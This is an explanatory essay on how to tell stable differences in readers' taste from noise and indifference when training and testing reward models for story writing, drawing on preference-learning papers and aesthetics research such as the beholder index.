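Suppose 100 readers each vote once between a plain story and an ornate one, and the result is 50–50. Half of them may love plain prose and half ornate prose, they may all switch depending on their mood, or they may have no preference and choose only because the survey requires it. A developer should cater to two tastes only in the first case, but the split is the same in all three. A reward model could predict that split perfectly without having learned anything about taste, so any check has to start with data that can distinguish these cases.

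### What one vote per person leaves out

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes each pair of texts by three quantities. The first is the overall lean of the vote. The second, τ, is persistent disagreement, measured as the variance across readers of each reader's average vote. A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, so a reader who always picks A averages 1 and a reader who picks at random averages 0. The third is the share of responses that express no preference.

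They prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the first quantity. A 50–50 vote is compatible with any τ from 0 (moods or indifference) to 1 (two firm camps). With a 90–10 vote, τ can be at most 0.36. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't narrow either range.

Using many different pairs of stories may not help either. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with two equally large camps of readers whose tastes are exact opposites. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all readers chose at random.

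They propose asking each person to pick a favourite from three texts. Suppose the texts are plain, bland and ornate, and readers who love plain prose pick plain over bland 88% of the time, while those who love ornate prose do so 12% of the time. With both groups combined, every pair still splits evenly. But when readers choose from all three, under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, bland gets only 12% of the votes, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random.

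With enough readers, one such choice from each can recover the whole mix of tastes, but only if each reader's score is a weighted sum of known features, the texts vary widely on those features, and the texts a reader sees do not depend on that reader's taste. The alternative is to collect many two-way votes from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the number of different comparisons must then grow with the number of parameters in the reward model, which is impractical unless a few shared features capture most of taste.

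The idea was tested on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once among short phrases describing behaviour. Models trained on three-way choices predicted the preferences of both opposed groups with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on two-way choices. Models trained with the personalities known reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the gap. A choice from three also carries more information than a choice from two, which may explain some of the improvement.

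*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how readers' opinions of different texts are correlated. Even when each text's scores follow a bell curve, pairwise votes can't show whether the people who love the plain story are the ones who dislike the ornate one, but asking readers to pick the best of three texts can. A system needs this information to guess a new reader's opinion of one story from their opinion of another.

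### How many votes would reveal average liking?

Because single votes don't record how strongly readers feel, the winning story may not be the one they like more on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this can reduce average satisfaction. The worst-case loss under RLHF and DPO can be unlimited, depending on which pairs people compare.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many times each person must judge the same pair to recover the ranking by average score. The number grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. A simpler method that estimates each person's scores and averages them can need a number that grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap can quadruple the repeats.

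One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random, so that most people answer only once or twice and a few answer many times. In simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task. Many datasets have fewer than this because people rarely judge the same pair again. A January 2024 release from the chatbot comparison site LM Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all their requests.

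These results rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts how consistently someone prefers one story into how strongly they prefer it. A reader who picks story A over story B 98 times in 100 is scored as liking A much more. But that reader might reliably choose the story with firmer rhymes and hardly care which one they get. Repeating the comparison can show that a preference is stable, but measuring how much it matters to the reader probably requires a different question, such as how much longer they would wait for the story they prefer.

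### Asking the same reader twice

Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple way to measure stable disagreement:

τ/2 = (how often two different readers disagree) − (how often one reader disagrees with their own earlier choice)

In each of the two towns that vote 70% for story A, two readers picked at random disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. In the town where everyone picks A seven times in ten, a reader asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time, so τ is 0. In the town with two firm camps, nobody changes their answer, so τ is 0.84.

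Repeats alone don't separate passing moods from indifference, because τ is 0 for both. An "about the same" button measures indifference but can't separate moods from firm camps. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested rules for deciding whether to average votes, personalize, or ask people for more information. With anonymous votes alone, the rules did little better than chance. They became reliable only with both repeats and an option to express no preference.

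A high τ isn't proof of taste, since a reader can make the same mistake twice. Someone who always picks the longer story without finishing either would look perfectly consistent. Estimates for a single pair are also imprecise. If 100 readers judge a pair twice and reverse 30% of their choices, the standard error for τ is at least 0.09, so averages over many pairs would be more useful.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people made the same choice when they judged a pair twice, though the pairs were chatbot answers rather than stories. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first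 called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Suppose each person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p. Two choices match if the person picks the favourite both times or misses it both times:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.8. A model that correctly identified everyone's favourite would predict about 80% of single votes, and doing better would also require predicting people's moods.

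The 80% is a rough ceiling because p may vary from pair to pair. If people were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, their repeats would also match 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. Other patterns fall between these extremes. The match rate would also rise if people remembered their first answers and fall if they really changed their minds. An answer of "about the same" the second time also counts as a mismatch.

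The sample is also small. With 75 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points, which puts p between 69% and 88% if p is the same for everyone. The uncertainty is larger than that because only ten people supplied the data. They may also have been more careful than the participants who didn't return.

In the study's main result, its reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not seen in training. Strong preferences repeated 73.9% of the time, which by the same calculation implies an accuracy ceiling between 74% and 85%. The paper describes the model's accuracy as approaching the repeat rate, but that rate isn't itself the ceiling, so the model could be almost at the ceiling or 12 points below it.

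The study also can't measure τ, because participants judged answers to their own questions and so didn't share pairs with one another.

### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Psychologists who study beauty have a standard way to separate these sources of disagreement. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, introduced it for faces. Everyone rates the same items twice, and a statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

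rating = overall average + item's general appeal + rater's generosity + rater's particular liking for the item + noise

Variation in general appeal is shared taste, and variation in particular liking is private taste. The beholder index is the private part of the two:

beholder index = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

An index of 0 means everyone's stable preferences agree, and 1 means they have nothing in common. A second version of the index also counts a rater's generosity as private taste, because someone who rates everything highly may really enjoy everything more.

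Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. The 95 participants, all women and mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and again a week later. The table shows the results for the half who rated according to their own taste.

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
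|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater's generosity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The second session is needed to separate private taste from noise. With only one rating per person, counting both as private taste would raise the index from 0.74 to 0.81 for art and from 0.36 to 0.50 for faces.

Average ratings can also be reliable when individual tastes differ. The average ratings of the artworks had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, although individual raters' scores correlated with each other at only about 0.2. Averaging 47 people's scores cancels most of their individual differences. Hönekopp criticized researchers for treating high values of alpha as evidence that people share standards of beauty. A reward model could likewise predict average ratings of stories very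 well and still be a poor guide to what any one reader wants.

The instructions also affect the ratings. When Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the raters to judge as people in general would, the index fell to 0.68 for art and 0.27 for faces. Annotators asked to choose the "better" story may similarly report what they expect others to like, so a study of taste should ask which story they would rather read themselves.

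The index can vary within an art form, depending on which items people judge. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports values from 0.59 for speech directed at infants to 0.75 for speech directed at adults. Hönekopp warned that a set of very similar items can make private taste look too important. Including many incoherent stories would raise the shared share of taste because nearly everyone would reject them, while using only polished stories would raise the private share.

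### What a study of writing would need

Studies of reading suggest that private taste is important, but they don't measure it cleanly. *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017) found that people disagreed strongly about which haiku and sonnets were most appealing, though they generally agreed about whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative.

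*Are some books better than others?* (2025) analysed almost 500,000 ratings after removing readers who gave every book the same score. Differences between books accounted for 4.3% of the variation, and readers' overall tendency to rate high or low accounted for 23.1%. In a sample of expert readers, the share due to books rose to 7.7%. These figures don't give a beholder index, because a reader's overall tendency is mainly generosity, and without repeat ratings most of the remaining variation could be either private taste or noise. People also choose their own books, so they seldom rate ones they expect to hate.

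A better study would give every reader the same short texts and repeat the ratings after a delay. This is feasible for poems. In *The Power of Brevity* (Chaudhuri, 2025), 51 people evaluated 140 short poems, and a second session of the same size would provide the repeat ratings. Reading 100 stories of 300 words each would take about two hours at a normal pace, so a study could spread each session over several days.

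When a reader rates a story again after rereading it, a changed rating isn't necessarily noise, because a twist surprises a reader only once and a difficult story may improve the second time. Researchers could avoid rereading by instead checking whether a reader's departures from the consensus on half of the stories predict their departures on the other half. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) used this approach for judgements about emotional situations. The departures in the two halves correlated at 0.66, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities.

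This test doesn't require anyone to read a text twice, but it detects only habits that carry over between texts, such as a general liking for ornate prose. It would miss a reader's stable love for one particular story, which the beholder index would count as private taste. A study could use the split for everyone and ask a smaller group to reread some stories, which would show how much the split misses.

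### Four tests of a reward model

With suitable data, researchers could test several things that accuracy alone doesn't show.

The first test is calibration. Researchers collect all the pairs on which the reward model predicts that one text will get 70% of the votes, then check whether those texts get about 70% on average. They group pairs because even 25 votes on a single pair leave a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Calibration is necessary, but a model can achieve it without learning anything. If the order of the texts is random, a model that predicts 50% for the first text in every pair is calibrated.

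Proper scoring rules address this weakness. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote, counted as 1 or 0. If the true share is s and the prediction is q, the expected score is

s(1 − s) + (q − s)²

A lower Brier score is better. Part of the score comes from disagreement among readers and is the same for every model tested on the same pairs of stories, so models can be compared fairly only on the same pairs. When 70% of readers prefer one story in a pair, predicting 70% scores 0.21 on average, predicting 50% scores 0.25, and predicting 99% scores 0.29.

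The logarithmic penalty used to train reward models is also a proper scoring rule. But a model can overfit its training votes, so researchers should score it on pairs it hasn't seen. If people can say that a story is much better, slightly better or about the same, the model should predict a probability for each option. Researchers can then score the whole distribution, which shows whether an even split came from strong feelings or indifference.

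The third test uses people who contributed no training data. Researchers give the model some of a new reader's choices, have it predict the rest, and compare its accuracy with that of a model given only the crowd's vote shares. The gain over the crowd model is evidence of personal taste, and repeating some comparisons with the same reader shows how much gain is possible.

Without the comparison, a reward model's success with new people may reflect only shared taste. The reward model in the memory study gave everyone the same weights, and the number of headings and the length of the answer influenced it most. It could do well with new people because many of them liked the same layout.

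The test should also cover genres in which the new reader hasn't voted. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), the same people rated artworks, fashion and landscapes. A person's overall level of agreement with the group carried over from one domain to another, but their disagreements about particular qualities did not. Someone who dislikes ornate ghost stories may therefore still enjoy ornate comedies.

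Finally, researchers can train a language model with the reward model and sample many stories per prompt. They could have readers sort the stories by style and plot, then compare the mix with the one the developer intended. They should repeat this for several values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, because that also affects variety.

An example shows why one test can't replace the others. Suppose 70% of readers always prefer plain stories and 30% always prefer ornate ones. The table compares three reward models, and its last column assumes that the reference model writes both styles equally often and that β is 0.1.

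| Reward model's prediction | Average predicted vote for plain | Brier score | Accuracy for individual readers | Plain stories after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for plain, for everyone | 70% | 0.21 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 99% for plain, for everyone | 99% | 0.29 | 70% | over 99.99% |
| 99% for each reader's own favourite | 70% | below 0.01 | 100% | over 99.99% if training averages the scores, 70% if each reader has their own model |

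The first reward model passes the calibration test and has the best Brier score possible without information about who is reading. But it fails to predict the minority's votes, and the language model trained on it almost never writes an ornate story. The third reward model predicts every reader's votes correctly, yet a language model trained on its average scores also almost never writes an ornate story.

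Language models may be poor substitutes for human readers in these tests, although they would be cheaper. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to estimate how likely people were to choose various flights, restaurants and products. Each model's top choices were stable when the researchers repeated the question, but different models gave very different answers. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely airports less than 13% of the time. A simulated reader could therefore easily pass a repeat test while having preferences that few people share.

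### Whose taste, and at what time?

All of these tests compare a reward model with a group of readers, but none of them determines which readers to choose. The Stanford course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* argues that choosing whom to ask is a decision about values, even when it looks like a technical detail.

The choice of raters can change how much disagreement a reward model has to represent. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* compares two groups who rated the same 2,345 artworks. Among 129 university students in Japan and China, individual differences were only a quarter to a third as large as in the other group, and the smaller number of raters didn't explain the gap. A reward model that gives each artwork a single score for everyone might pass when tested on the students but fail on the other group.

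A representative sample of a chatbot's users would suit a developer who wants to satisfy those users, but it would leave out anyone who has already given up on the chatbot's stories. Sampling the general public would include people who never read fiction, and sampling keen readers would give more weight to experience, as Hume wanted. Researchers can report results for each group separately, but a developer who trains one default model still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

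A preference that lasts three days or a week is stable enough to predict, but the reader might not keep it after reading more widely. If someone learns to enjoy ornate prose between two sessions, the beholder index counts at least part of the change as noise. Readers who mostly see chatbot stories may also come to prefer them through familiarity. A reward model trained on their later votes would then fit their taste better, even though the stories had not improved.

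Researchers could study whether reading more widely changes people's taste. They could ask readers to judge a set of stories, give some of them a wide range of fiction over a year, and then ask all of them to judge the same stories again. If the two groups' judgments diverged, the developer would know that present taste depends on what people have had the chance to read. Someone would still have to choose between serving readers' current taste and serving the taste they might develop, and many readers would reasonably want to make that choice themselves.
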